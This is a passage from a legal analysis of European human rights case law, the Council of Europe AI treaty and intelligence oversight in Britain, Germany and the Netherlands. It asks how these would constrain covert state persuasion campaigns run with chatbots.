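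The best evidence of the need for bulk interception came from Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who had read a great deal of secret material. The reviewer's team considered informers, commercial cyber-defence products and wiretaps on known suspects, and concluded that no combination of them could replace bulk interception. The Court, which had not seen the secret material, relied on the reviewer and agreed that the power was "of vital importance". The reviewer's findings are considerably better evidence than a minister's word, but they show only that bulk interception is useful, not that any particular use of it is proportionate.

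The critics' worry about the global assessment has some basis in the Swedish judgment. The Court excused Sweden for leaving the duty to keep detailed logs to the FRA's internal instructions, though it held that the law should contain this duty. It also excused the lack of any rule requiring officials to cancel a permit that was no longer needed. Both times it relied on the supervisors to prevent abuse. But it did not excuse the weak review of complaints or the transfers abroad, and it found Britain's system inadequate without independent approval, despite the country's strong tribunal. So far, the Court has been more lenient on details than on the main safeguards.

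The Court is also less strict in one respect than the EU's Court of Justice, which lets a state make companies keep everyone's data only while the country faces a serious threat. The Court does not require such a threat for bulk interception, so a state can run it indefinitely if its safeguards are good enough. Voorhoof (2021), in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, notes that the Court did not examine the 2016 act that had replaced the British law by then. That act added a requirement that judges approve warrants.

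### Rulings since 2021

In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (January 2022), two lawyers and two organisations challenged Bulgaria's surveillance law and its rules on storing communications data. The Court found that both violated Article 8. Bulgarian law already required a judge's approval, but a court that issued many of the warrants used wording so general that it could have justified almost any request. The Court also held that when companies store everyone's communications data for the authorities, the state must provide the same kinds of safeguards as for secret surveillance. Bulgaria had already lost a similar case in 2007, so a Strasbourg judgment does not guarantee that a state will fix its system.

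The next important case was brought by two people outside Britain, Joshua Wieder, an American IT professional, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian security researcher living in Germany. They suspected that GCHQ had intercepted their messages, but the British tribunal refused to examine their complaints because they were abroad. In Strasbourg, the government argued that the Convention did not protect them because they were outside British jurisdiction. The Court rejected this argument in September 2023. It held that the interference with their privacy took place in Britain, where GCHQ intercepted, searched and used messages. It compared this to searching a house in Britain while the owner is abroad, which would clearly fall within British jurisdiction.

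The Court then found a violation for the same reasons as in 2021. Computer Weekly's *GCHQ breached privacy rights of IT professional and security researcher* reports that the ruling makes Britain answerable for unlawfully spying on people who live abroad. The Court's reasoning depends on what the agency does in Britain, so it is less clear that the ruling would help foreigners whom a state tries to persuade by sending them messages.

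*Podchasov v. Russia* (February 2024) limited the means a state can use to access private messages. Russian law required messaging services to store the content of users' messages for up to six months and data about them for a year, and to give the security services whatever they needed to decode encrypted messages. The FSB ordered Telegram to help decode the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram replied that it could not do so without weakening encryption for everyone, and Anton Podchasov, a user, complained. The Court held that storing everyone's messages while giving the authorities direct access without adequate safeguards was unlawful. It also held that requiring services to decode end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate if it weakened protection for all users. The ruling had little effect in Russia, which had left the Council of Europe in 2022, but it matters for other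 governments that want access to encrypted chats.

In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (May 2024), a lawyer and four people who worked for civil society groups won without proving that anyone had watched them. The Court found fault with Poland's rules on surveillance by the police and intelligence services, its general storage of communications data and a 2016 anti-terrorism law. Polish courts had to give reasons when they refused a surveillance request but not when they granted one. The anti-terrorism law let the head of the internal security agency put foreigners under surveillance for up to three months without asking a court.

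In 2026, the European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to other kinds of secret state activity. In February, it found in *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026) that Hungary had ordered "integrity testing" of state employees indiscriminately and let officials use secret intelligence methods for it without adequate safeguards. Bulgaria's national security agency had refused to tell a human rights organisation and another applicant whether it had gathered intelligence on them. In April, the Court held in *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026) that Bulgarian law gave them too little protection against arbitrary use of their data.

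The ruling closest to covert persuasion is *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026), because it deals with people who pretend to be someone else. Bulgarian law let the secret services place undercover agents inside organisations and professions such as law. The association Green Alliance complained, and on 17 February the Court held unanimously that the existence of these rules alone interfered with the association's Article 8 rights, so it did not have to show that an agent had joined it.

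According to ACA-Europe's *Flash News* (2026), the services could place agents inside organisations on broad grounds, in many fields and with no time limit. Nobody could effectively oversee the agents, and there was no remedy against unlawful use. Vassileva (2026), in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, stresses that the Court reached this result in the sensitive area of national security. The judgment became final in May. The Court has yet to decide a case about a chatbot that joins a group under a false name and tries to change its members' minds.

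## The Council of Europe's AI treaty, Bradshaw v United Kingdom and the right to form opinions

The European Court of Human Rights built its surveillance safeguards on the right to privacy, but a government can manipulate people without intercepting their messages. No human rights treaty in force in Europe contains an express right not to be manipulated by the state. A new Council of Europe treaty on AI comes close by protecting people's ability to form opinions, but it exempts national security, and too few parties have ratified it for it to enter into force. For now, anyone suing over state manipulation would have to rely on older rights that courts have mostly applied to elections, schools and religion.

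### What the AI treaty protects

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), which was opened for signature in Vilnius, has two articles that bear on manipulation. Article 5 requires governments to have measures that seek to stop AI from undermining democratic institutions. It also requires them to protect democratic processes, including people's "ability to freely form opinions". Article 7 requires respect for human dignity and individual autonomy. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them. Unlike the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, these articles do not depend on significant harm.

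Governments have a lot of room in how they meet these duties, and can use existing laws, guidance or internal procedures. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), which records what the drafters intended, says the treaty creates no new human rights and does not change existing standards on freedom of expression. It justifies the protection of opinions on the grounds that democracy assumes people can form an opinion, act on it and influence decisions made on their behalf. Its two examples of how a government might protect this ability are cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections and measures against misinformation. Neither example involves a government manipulating its own people, though the wording of Article 5 is broad enough to cover that.

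In a 2019 declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithms, the Council of Europe's ministers had already warned that personalised persuasion could weaken people's capacity to form opinions and make independent decisions. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, wanted the future treaty to limit the risk of states and companies using AI to control people. The finished treaty does not ban any particular use of AI.

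### The security exemption and the defence clause

Under Article 3(2), a government does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This exemption is broader than the AI Act's, which covers only uses that are exclusively for national security. The explanatory report narrows the treaty's exemption somewhat by keeping ordinary police work under the treaty, along with any use of a multi-purpose system for something other than national security. But police work is exempt when national security interests are at stake, and the government will usually be the first to judge whether they are.

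To qualify for the exemption, security activities must be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and must respect the country's democratic institutions and processes. According to the explanatory report, an activity that interferes with human rights must therefore have a basis in law, respect the essence of those rights, and be necessary and proportionate where the relevant human rights treaty requires it. Europeans gain little from the human rights condition, because the European Court of Human Rights already applies the same tests.

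The condition about democracy could add more. If an intelligence service secretly used chatbots to turn voters against a political party, it would be hard to describe that as respecting democratic processes, even if the service sincerely believed the party threatened the country. But the explanatory report ties the condition to democratic processes as domestic law provides for them, in line with international law. A government whose parliament had authorised such operations would argue that it had met the condition.

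Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" without conditions, so an army could avoid the treaty more easily than an intelligence service running an identical campaign. The phrase comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. Other international law still applies to military AI. To use the exclusion, the army would have to argue that its campaign was a matter of defence. That is easy when the audience is an invading force and much harder when it is the country's own civilians, but the treaty does not define defence.

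### Who has ratified it

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members (Eunews, 2024). By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member of the Council. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) shows that Britain and the United States signed on the first day but have not ratified.

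The EU ratified in May 2026 and declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, which has its own national security exemption. No EU country has signed in its own name. A second declaration limits the EU's commitment to matters within its competence, so the treaty would probably add little to the rules that already bind, for example, the French or Hungarian intelligence services.

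Even in force, the treaty would not let anyone sue a government in an international court. Governments will report to a conference of the treaty's parties. The treaty may have more influence when judges cite it, because the European Court of Human Rights often uses other international texts to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights. It did so at length in its first case on foreign interference in elections.

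### Bradshaw: a duty to protect voters

Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith won seats in the British Parliament in December 2019. They believed that Russia had interfered in the 2014 Scottish independence referendum, the 2016 Brexit referendum and the 2019 general election. According to their complaint, Russia's methods included disinformation, cyberattacks, leaks of hacked documents and teams of paid commenters.

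The three applicants in Bradshaw v United Kingdom relied mainly on two parliamentary reports. In February 2019 a House of Commons committee described strong evidence that hostile states were influencing democratic processes. In a report on Russia published in July 2020, the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's intelligence agencies, found that the government had apparently neither seen nor looked for evidence of successful interference. The government accepted that Russian actors had almost certainly tried to interfere in the 2019 election by spreading leaked official documents, but it did not order the independent investigation the applicants wanted. British courts refused to hear their challenge.

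In Strasbourg, the three applicants relied on Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to hold elections in which people can freely express their opinion when choosing a legislature. They argued that this required states to investigate credible allegations of interference and to have effective laws against it. The government replied that nobody had stopped anyone from voting or miscounted a vote, and that people vote for so many reasons that one false post was unlikely to change anyone's choice. It also feared that such an investigation would look partisan.

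In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom*, decided on 22 July 2025, the Court held that the right to free elections extends to the political information that circulates before a vote. If interference by a hostile state created a real risk of destroying the essence of that right, the Convention might require the government to protect its elections and keep its measures under review. Lawyers call this a positive obligation, a duty to protect a right as well as not to violate it.

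The Court did not impose the duty to investigate that the applicants had asked for. When someone dies at the hands of the police, the state must investigate so that it can identify and punish those responsible. The Court thought elections were different, because the point of investigating foreign interference is mainly to understand the threat. But it said a "flagrant failure" to investigate credible allegations could violate the right if it left the government unable to protect voters.

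### Why the Court deferred to the government

The Court gave governments a wide margin of appreciation in how they respond, partly because nobody can say how much such campaigns affect votes. The Intelligence and Security Committee had called the effect of Russia's efforts "difficult – if not impossible – to assess". In an earlier case about parties that overspent on advertising, the Court likewise could not tell how many votes the extra money had won.

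Governments agree that the threat is serious but have not agreed on what to do about it. The Court warned that measures against disinformation can restrict free speech, and that governments might abuse them to interfere in their own elections. It gave the example of Russia's law labelling critical organisations and journalists as "foreign agents", which it had already found to violate the Convention.

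The Court unanimously found no violation, holding that Britain had done enough to stay within this margin. Two parliamentary committees had investigated, and Parliament had since passed three laws that created an offence of foreign interference and a register of foreign influence, required digital campaign material to name its promoter, and put new duties on online platforms. The applicants called this "too little, too late". All three laws received royal assent after the applicants filed their complaint in March 2022, but the Court still counted them in Britain's favour.

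In *The Bradshaw Show* (2026), a commentary on the judgment, the legal scholar Babette De Naeyer concludes that there were no real winners, since Britain won the case but the applicants got the Court to extend states' duties. The Court refused to send the case to its Grand Chamber, so the judgment is final.

The standard is very hard for applicants to meet, and it rests partly on evidence that has since improved. The Court cited a 2017 Council of Europe report to show that nobody had measured the influence of disinformation campaigns. The chatbot experiments now show how far one conversation moves people's opinions. The Court did not have this evidence in 2017 and did not discuss it in 2025. The experiments do not show that any campaign has changed an election result, so a future court could still reach the same conclusion about a foreign campaign.

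### When the government influences its own voters

De Naeyer notes that the judgment does not resolve what happens when disinformation comes from domestic politicians or the government itself. The applicants had argued that interference from abroad and interference from the state did not differ in principle. If anything, the case against the state is stronger. The Court deferred to Britain because it is unclear how to counter a foreign campaign effectively, but a government can stop a campaign it is running itself.

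The closest rulings concern television. In *Manole and Others v. Moldova* (2009), a case about freedom of expression, the Court held that a state that sets up a public broadcaster must ensure it offers a range of views. It ruled against Moldova after journalists at the state broadcaster complained of political control. In *Communist Party of Russia and Others v. Russia* (2012), two parties and six opposition candidates complained that the main television channels had been biased in the 2003 parliamentary election. The Court agreed that Russia had a duty to allow different viewpoints on air, but found no violation because the opposition had received some airtime.

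If biased coverage on national television did not violate the right to free elections, a modest covert campaign probably would not either. However, Russian viewers could see which channel they were watching, whereas people talking to a fake neighbour do not know they are hearing from the government and so cannot discount what it tells them. The television rulings are about whose views get heard, but a covert campaign could impair people's ability to choose even when every party has plenty of airtime.

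The right to free elections also covers only the choice of a legislature. The Strasbourg court noted that the Brexit referendum fell outside it. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in which Russia had allegedly interfered. The candidate Călin Georgescu complained, but the Strasbourg court rejected his complaint because the election was not for parliament. A government that secretly campaigned before a referendum, or used a chatbot to keep people away from a protest, would not breach this right.

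Proof would be another obstacle. The Court accepted that in principle any voter could be a victim of a state's failure to protect an election, but a complainant would need "reasonable and convincing evidence" that the failure was likely to destroy the essence of the right. In surveillance cases, by contrast, widespread suspicion can be enough if people have no effective remedy in their own country. The Court avoided deciding whether the three MPs qualified as victims.

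Judge András Jakab agreed with the result but wanted the Court to draw on the surveillance cases. In a separate opinion that no other judge joined, he argued that people cannot be sure how far a covert operation influenced an election, just as they cannot be sure whether anyone tapped their phone, and that private individuals lack the means to investigate. The more harm the Court requires them to prove, he wrote, the stronger the case for making the state investigate. This argument applies even more strongly to a state's own campaign, because the government already holds the evidence.

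### Schools and barracks

Two older lines of rulings deal more directly with manipulation. In *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), three Danish couples objected to compulsory sex education in state primary schools. The Court found no violation, but held that schools must present information in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and that the state may not aim at indoctrination that fails to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions.

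This is the Convention's clearest limit on a state's power to shape beliefs, and it depends on the state's aim as well as its methods. A defence ministry that secretly used chatbots to teach 14-year-olds one view of a war would be doing something very like what the Court forbade. But the rule would be hard to apply to adults on social media, because it comes from a provision on education that protects parents' convictions. Adults can also leave a conversation, unlike children who have to attend school, although a chatbot that hides what it is removes one of the main reasons they might leave.

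The other line of rulings began with the case of Minos Kokkinakis, a Greek Jehovah's Witness convicted of proselytism, or trying to convert someone. The Strasbourg court ruled in his favour in 1993, distinguishing ordinary efforts to share one's faith from improper proselytism. Improper proselytism might involve offering material advantages, putting pressure on people in distress or need, or even brainwashing. A chatbot that looks for people with debts or a recent bereavement and exploits their fears closely resembles the improper kind.

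In *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), the Court applied this distinction to three Pentecostal officers in the Greek air force, whom Greek courts had convicted of trying to convert civilians and lower-ranking airmen. The Court found that the convictions involving the airmen did not violate the Convention. A subordinate may find it difficult to walk away when a superior starts a conversation, and three of the airmen had felt under pressure to take part. The convictions involving civilians did violate the Convention, because the officers had no such power over them.

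The same words can therefore be lawful persuasion between equals and improper pressure from a superior. If an army used a chatbot to question recruits about their loyalty and argue with the doubters, the recruits might feel unable to log off, and the ruling would help them. The ruling fits a covert chatbot less well. A chatbot that poses as a classmate and talks a young man into enlisting has no rank, and he gives in because he thinks they are equals.

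In both Greek cases, the state was punishing individuals for pressuring others. The Court had to decide only whether Greece was allowed to protect people from that pressure. It did not have to decide whether the Convention required Greece to protect them or to refrain from similar pressure itself. It would be odd if a state could jail an officer for pressuring airmen and then do the same thing as policy, but no ruling has yet settled whether it can.

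### Freedom of thought as an absolute right

Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. A state may restrict how people express their religion or beliefs, for example to protect public safety, but the article gives no grounds for restricting what they think. Lawyers therefore call this inner part of the right absolute. A government cannot justify interfering with it as necessary or proportionate, even on national security grounds.

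There may be a gap in wartime, because Article 15 lets states suspend Article 9 as well as Article 8. But the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds nearly all European states, does not let them suspend freedom of thought even then, and the Convention forbids suspensions that break a state's other treaty duties.

Such strong protection would be very useful against covert persuasion if it covers manipulation. In *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century* (2017), the British human rights lawyer Susie Alegre argued that it does. She identifies three parts of the right: people may keep their thoughts to themselves, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, and nobody may manipulate their thoughts. Courts have had little occasion to apply the last part because until recently people had few ways to read or influence another person's thoughts. Companies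 can now infer people's moods and personalities from their online activity and use the results to influence them.

The psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones developed the idea in *The Autonomous Mind* (2019). He argues that the purpose of the right is mental autonomy, and that lawyers should start by identifying the mental processes it depends on, such as control over one's attention and the capacity to reason. He would extend absolute protection to activities that are practically part of thinking, such as keeping a diary or searching the internet. He also argues that governments must protect people from companies that undermine their autonomy.

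The argument has a good basis in the text of the treaties, since a freedom of thought that allowed the state to control people's thoughts would mean very little. It also suits secret operations, because a court would need to decide only whether an operation amounted to manipulation, without judging its benefits, for which only the intelligence service has seen the evidence. But courts have seldom ruled on freedom of thought apart from religion and conscience, and the European Court of Human Rights has not found that a government violated it by manipulating people with messages.

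### Why an absolute right may have to be narrow

Governments routinely try to change people's minds, for example by campaigning against smoking, advertising for soldiers and frightening drivers with pictures of car crashes. If every attempt to influence thought violated an absolute right, all of this would be illegal, because a court could not take into account the lives that a road safety campaign saved. Judges would avoid that result by reading the right narrowly, perhaps so narrowly that it covered only drugs, brainwashing or threats. Most manipulative chatbots would then fall outside it.

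Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, German legal scholars, argue in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014) that whether an influence is permissible depends partly on how it reaches the mind. They treat drugs and brain stimulation, which bypass a person's control, more strictly than words or images, which a person perceives and can usually evaluate. By that test, most of what a chatbot writes would be permissible, although they accept that some messages also bypass people's control.

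Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed a broader approach in 2021, which considers whether the person consented, whether the influence was hidden, whether there was a large imbalance of power, and whether it caused harm. These questions separate the cases better. An anti-smoking poster raises little concern under any of them, while an intelligence service's fake classmate raises serious concern under at least the first three. But the answers are matters of degree, which judges usually handle by weighing interests against each other, and an absolute right is supposed to rule that out.

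The problem is sharper in security cases. Suppose a security service believes that a 19-year-old is about to join a bomb plot, and has a chatbot pose as a friend and talk him out of it. With enough evidence, the service could lawfully tap his phone, search his home and have him arrested. But if manipulating him violates an absolute right, the service may not lie to him about who is writing, even if the lie would keep him out of prison and save lives. The Convention has other absolute prohibitions, above all the ban on torture, but few people would put a deceptive chat in the same category.

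One answer is to reserve the absolute right for the worst cases, where an operation largely takes over someone's capacity to decide. An example would be a chatbot that isolated a suicidal man from his family for months and became his only source of advice. Other manipulation would come under rights that a state may limit for good reasons. The right to respect for private life in Article 8 covers psychological integrity, and *Bradshaw* lists cyberviolence among the cases in which a grave attack on that integrity obliged the state to investigate. A victim of extreme manipulation might therefore get the investigation that the three MPs could not.

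The right to freedom of expression in Article 10 includes the freedom to hold opinions and receive information "without interference by public authority". In *Bradshaw*, the Court accepted that disinformation could interfere with the right to receive information. Jakab added that enough digital "noise" might violate that right. He also thought Article 10 obliges states to ensure that social media users can tell whether they are dealing with a person or a bot. A state could hardly meet that duty while running undisclosed bots itself. The University of Southampton's *Free Elections and “Turning Down the Noise” on Online Platforms* reads his opinion as a basis for protecting people from impersonation, covert amplification and similar techniques when these keep them from judging political information for themselves.

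These rights would cover far more operations than an absolute freedom of thought could, though the state could try to justify those operations. National security is a permitted aim under both articles, so the service that talked the 19-year-old out of a bomb plot might well win. But it would first have to show that a sufficiently clear law authorised the deception. A general power to run informers, written before chatbots existed, might not be enough.

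## Intelligence oversight in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands

Few targets of covert manipulation know enough to sue, so any early check has to come from someone who can see an intelligence service's files. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have all given independent bodies that access, along with the power to stop some operations before they start, mostly those that collect data. An operation that only sends people messages can often begin without independent approval, though inspectors may be able to examine it later.

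### Approving a warrant in Britain

Suppose GCHQ wants to intercept the traffic on an internet cable and search it for messages from a foreign sabotage group. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, it asks the Foreign Secretary for a bulk interception warrant. If the minister considers the interception necessary and proportionate, a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, reviews the decision. Officials call this the "double lock" because GCHQ cannot start until both have approved. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight body, for a final decision.

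Once interception begins, inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) check whether GCHQ is following the rules. They can demand documents, but their recommendations do not bind the agency. Anyone who suspects misuse can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, whose rulings are binding.

According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the commissioners considered 3,059 targeted interception warrants in 2024 and refused one. They refused none of the 27 bulk interception warrants. Across all the powers they review, they refused 13 applications and asked for more information in 93 cases, most of which they approved after the agency explained or revised its request. The low refusal rate could mean that agencies prepare their applications carefully or that the commissioners defer to them, and the figures alone do not show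 which.

### What went wrong at MI5

The double lock works only if the people approving a warrant know how the agency behaves. In January 2023 the tribunal ruled on a case that the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty had brought against MI5, the domestic security service. It found that from late 2014 until 2019 MI5 had kept intercepted data without proper arrangements for reviewing and deleting it, and that senior staff should have acted much sooner. Ministers had signed warrants, and judicial commissioners had later approved them, believing that these safeguards worked. The tribunal also held that some of the Home Secretary's approvals were unlawful because the Home Office had failed to follow up warning signs. It did not cancel the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data, because it thought this would damage national security.

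The tribunal also depends on what MI5 tells it. The BBC had investigated an MI5 informant, known in court as X, whose former partner "Beth" said he had abused her and used his MI5 role to control her. When she complained to the tribunal, MI5 testified that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents are. In fact, an MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist that X was an agent while trying to talk the BBC out of a story about him. MI5 apologised in 2025 for giving false evidence.

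On 2 July 2025 the High Court, which had received the same false evidence, found serious flaws in MI5's internal inquiries into what had happened. The tribunal gave its judgment on 30 July. According to IPCO, the Prime Minister directed the Investigatory Powers Commissioner on 16 September to investigate how the false evidence came about. The error was discovered because the BBC had kept records of its conversations with MI5. The target of a covert chatbot would be less likely to have evidence to challenge the service's account.

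Inspectors also found that MI5 and GCHQ could not locate a considerable number of USB sticks, laptops and similar devices that might have held secret material, though most were encrypted or protected by a PIN. Both agencies had also asked companies to hand over communications data voluntarily, which an official code of practice restricted. The agencies argued that customers could expect such disclosures because the legislation allowed them. The commissioner rejected this as "wholly unrealistic" and concluded that the agencies had made an error, but accepted that following the code strictly would be unworkable. The government removed the restriction from the code in June 2025.

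### British operations that try to change minds

Britain has said more than most countries about its covert influence work. It set up the National Cyber Force in 2020 with staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and MI6, the foreign intelligence service. In 2023 the National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* set out a "doctrine of cognitive effect", or weakening opponents by changing how they see their situation. The force might, for example, make a terrorist group's systems unreliable so that its members lose confidence in the information they receive. Sometimes it aims to hide the interference from them.

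In some of these operations, the force covertly messages people who pose a threat to persuade them to change course, or tries to sow distrust within criminal gangs and terrorist cells. It also exposes states that run disinformation sites, without revealing its own role. The force describes its operations as precise and accountable, unlike its adversaries' mass disinformation, but it admits that the effect of covert work is often very hard to measure.

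*Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, called the National Cyber Force's paper a significant step towards openness. *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter with a more critical title, "The Illusion of Restraint".

More detailed evidence comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked about an older GCHQ unit, the Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group. Journalists published them from 2014 onwards. In training slides, the unit taught staff how to deceive people online and described its purpose as making things happen in the real or online world. A psychologist who studied the unit in 2011 listed its methods, including uploading persuasive videos to YouTube, creating Facebook groups and sending emails that appeared to come from someone else. The unit mostly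 worked against foreign targets, but it also used online personas to monitor domestic extremists such as the English Defence League. GCHQ replied that all its work was lawful and subject to rigorous oversight. If inspectors examined the unit's persuasion work, they have not published their conclusions.

### Which British approvals an influence operation needs

The National Cyber Force says that ministers approve its operations and that it obtains warrants under three Acts "as appropriate". The approvals an operation needs depend on its method, not on whether it is meant to change someone's mind.

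If the force hacks a gang member's account to send false messages to the rest of the gang, it needs an equipment interference warrant, which a judicial commissioner must usually approve first. Section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets the Foreign Secretary authorise acts abroad that would otherwise be unlawful in Britain, and one authorisation can cover a whole class of acts. No judge has to approve these authorisations, but IPCO reviews them afterwards.

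That review faltered in 2023, when IPCO's inspectors noticed that some applications for overseas authorisations cited documents they had not seen. The Foreign Office refused to hand them over. On 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, the Foreign Secretary upheld the refusal on the ground that the documents were outside IPCO's remit. No public authority had ever refused the commissioner a document before. The commissioner made a formal demand under his legal powers, and the next Foreign Secretary handed the documents over in September. The inspectors obtained them only because the applications had mentioned them.

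The third law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, covers informers and undercover officers. It defines a covert human intelligence source largely as a person who uses a relationship to obtain information secretly. This definition covers an officer who joins an extremist chat group under a false name to learn about its plans, but it may not cover one who joins only to talk members out of those plans. A chatbot does not fit the definition because it is not a person. The agencies could still treat such an operation as if the Act applied, and they would often have to, because a useful conversation usually produces information as well.

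Some operations, such as arguing with foreigners from invented social media accounts, involve no hacking, no informer and nothing otherwise unlawful. Lying about who you are online is not in itself a crime in Britain, so such an operation may need no warrant or overseas authorisation. GCHQ would still have to stay within its statutory functions and respect human rights law. A minister might well want to approve the operation, but no judge would review it in advance.

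The British system reaches further after the fact. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine the agencies' operations, though normally only once they have ended. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal can hear human rights claims against the intelligence services whatever method they used. Its most relevant ruling concerned the police. Mark Kennedy, an undercover officer who spent years among environmental activists, had deceived Kate Wilson into a long relationship. In 2021 the tribunal found that the police had violated her rights to private life, free expression and assembly, and her right not to suffer degrading treatment. It later awarded her about £229,000.

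The tribunal could therefore rule on a chatbot that won someone's trust under a false identity, and treat the deception as a wrong in itself. But Wilson was able to bring her case because activists had exposed Kennedy in 2010.

### Germany's 2020 ruling on foreign intelligence

Germany changed its oversight of foreign intelligence after a scandal that existing overseers had missed. In 2015 the public learned that the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) had searched intercepted traffic using selectors supplied by the American National Security Agency, some of which targeted European governments and companies. A 2016 law gave the BND's foreign surveillance a clearer legal basis but gave foreigners abroad little protection. Reporters Without Borders and a group of mostly foreign journalists challenged the law.

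On 19 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the rules and gave parliament until the end of 2021 to replace them. It held that the German constitution binds German authorities wherever they act, so a journalist in Azerbaijan can rely on it against the BND. Bulk interception remained permissible in principle, but the law had to limit its purposes, protect journalists and lawyers, and provide continuous independent supervision. One body had to make binding, court-like decisions, and another had to inspect the service on its own initiative. Both needed their own staff and budget, and the BND could not withhold material from them by citing promises of secrecy to foreign partners.

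This reasoning could help foreign targets of persuasion more than the Strasbourg court's 2023 ruling on GCHQ, which relied on the fact that the agency handled the messages inside Britain. However, the German court was ruling on the privacy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press, and it said that constitutional protection abroad might differ from one right to another. It is still unresolved whether a foreigner could rely on the constitution against a fake account run by the German state.

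### The Independent Control Council

Parliament responded with a new law that created the Independent Control Council, which began work in January 2022. If the BND wanted to search foreign traffic for messages from the sabotage group, its president or deputy would order the search. The council's judicial branch, six senior jurists elected by a parliamentary panel, would then check whether the order was lawful. The BND cannot normally start without the judicial branch's approval, although one member can give provisional approval in an emergency. The administrative branch inspects what the BND does afterwards and can take a dispute to the judicial branch for a binding decision.

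If the traffic had one end in Germany, a different body, the G10 Commission, would decide whether to allow the interception. It also hears complaints about such surveillance. People who think the BND has wrongly intercepted foreign traffic can sue in the Federal Administrative Court, but here again interception is hard to prove. In 2014 the court dismissed a Berlin lawyer's challenge to the BND's email searches because he could not show that the agency had captured any of his messages.

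Germany's parliament supervises the intelligence services as a whole through the Parliamentary Control Panel, whose members visit the services and hold public hearings, according to the Bundestag. The panel can demand files and question officials but cannot forbid an operation. Germany's data protection commissioner can also inspect the BND. In 2024 the commissioner sued the BND for refusing access to documents that the office considered essential for an inspection, according to *Zur Durchsetzung der BfDI-Kontrollbefugnisse Klage gegen Bundesnachrichtendienst erhoben* (2024).

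### A council for interception only

The Independent Control Council was set up to supervise technical surveillance (interception and hacking). This remit reflects the 2020 case and the BND's statutory job of gathering and analysing information about other countries. If a BND officer ran an online persona to change a foreign official's mind, the operation would not go to the council for approval. The parliamentary panel could ask about it, and a lawyer could argue that the BND had no authority to run it.

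Germany's domestic intelligence services are also outside the council's remit. In 2022 the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that federal and state services ran hundreds of fake far-right accounts on social media. Officers used the accounts to gather information, but had to post extremist material to seem credible. These posts add to the propaganda the services are monitoring, even though nobody intends them to persuade. Replacing the officers with chatbots would make it much cheaper to run thousands of such accounts.

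The German government now wants the BND to do more than collect information. A draft law of more than 300 pages contains new operational as well as investigative powers, according to *Germany's Reform of Foreign and Military Intelligence*, the record of a discussion held by the Berlin think tank interface. Thorsten Frei, the head of the Chancellery, gave jamming drones' radio signals and disabling hostile agents' cryptocurrency wallets as examples, osna.fm reported in *Germany Hints at BND Power Expansion, Critics Demand Balanced Reform & Oversight*. Neither example involves persuasion, but a general power to act against threats abroad could also cover covert messages unless the law excluded them.

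Critics of the plans object to how these powers would be supervised. Opposition politicians fear that the reform will weaken control of the service, according to Table.Media's *Security.Table*. The outgoing data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called it "complete nonsense" to widen the services' powers while removing them from her office's supervision, as quoted in heise online's *BfDI*. Supporters could reply that one specialised supervisor is better than several overlapping ones, which is reasonable if that supervisor can review the new operations as well as the old interceptions. Otherwise, the BND would gain powers that no independent body approves.

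### The Dutch prior-approval board

In the Netherlands, the civilian service AIVD asks the interior minister for permission to use an intrusive power such as hacking, and the military service MIVD asks the defence minister. If the minister agrees, the request goes to the TIB, a board of two members with judicial experience and one technical expert. The board checks that the measure is necessary, proportionate and as targeted as possible, that no milder method would work, and that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The service may not go ahead if the board finds the minister's permission unlawful. In an emergency the service can start with the minister's oral permission, but it must destroy what it has collected if the board later objects.

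The TIB assessed 4,615 requests in 2025 and rejected 206, or 4.5%. This is far higher than the British rejection rate, but the two are hard to compare. British commissioners often ask an agency to improve its application before they decide, whereas nearly 70% of the Dutch rejections led to an amended request that the board approved. More than a quarter of the rejections of AIVD requests were avoidable, for instance because the request left out required information. The board thinks this was partly because the service had cut back its internal legal checks.

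Others raised questions of principle. The services often wanted to use intrusive powers on people or companies who were not suspected of any threat but might have information about someone who was. The board allows this in some cases, but not on the scale the services would like. It also doubts whether intercepting internet cables yields enough intelligence to justify the intrusion, and considers this when the services ask to continue the interception.

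### The Dutch review committee and the temporary law

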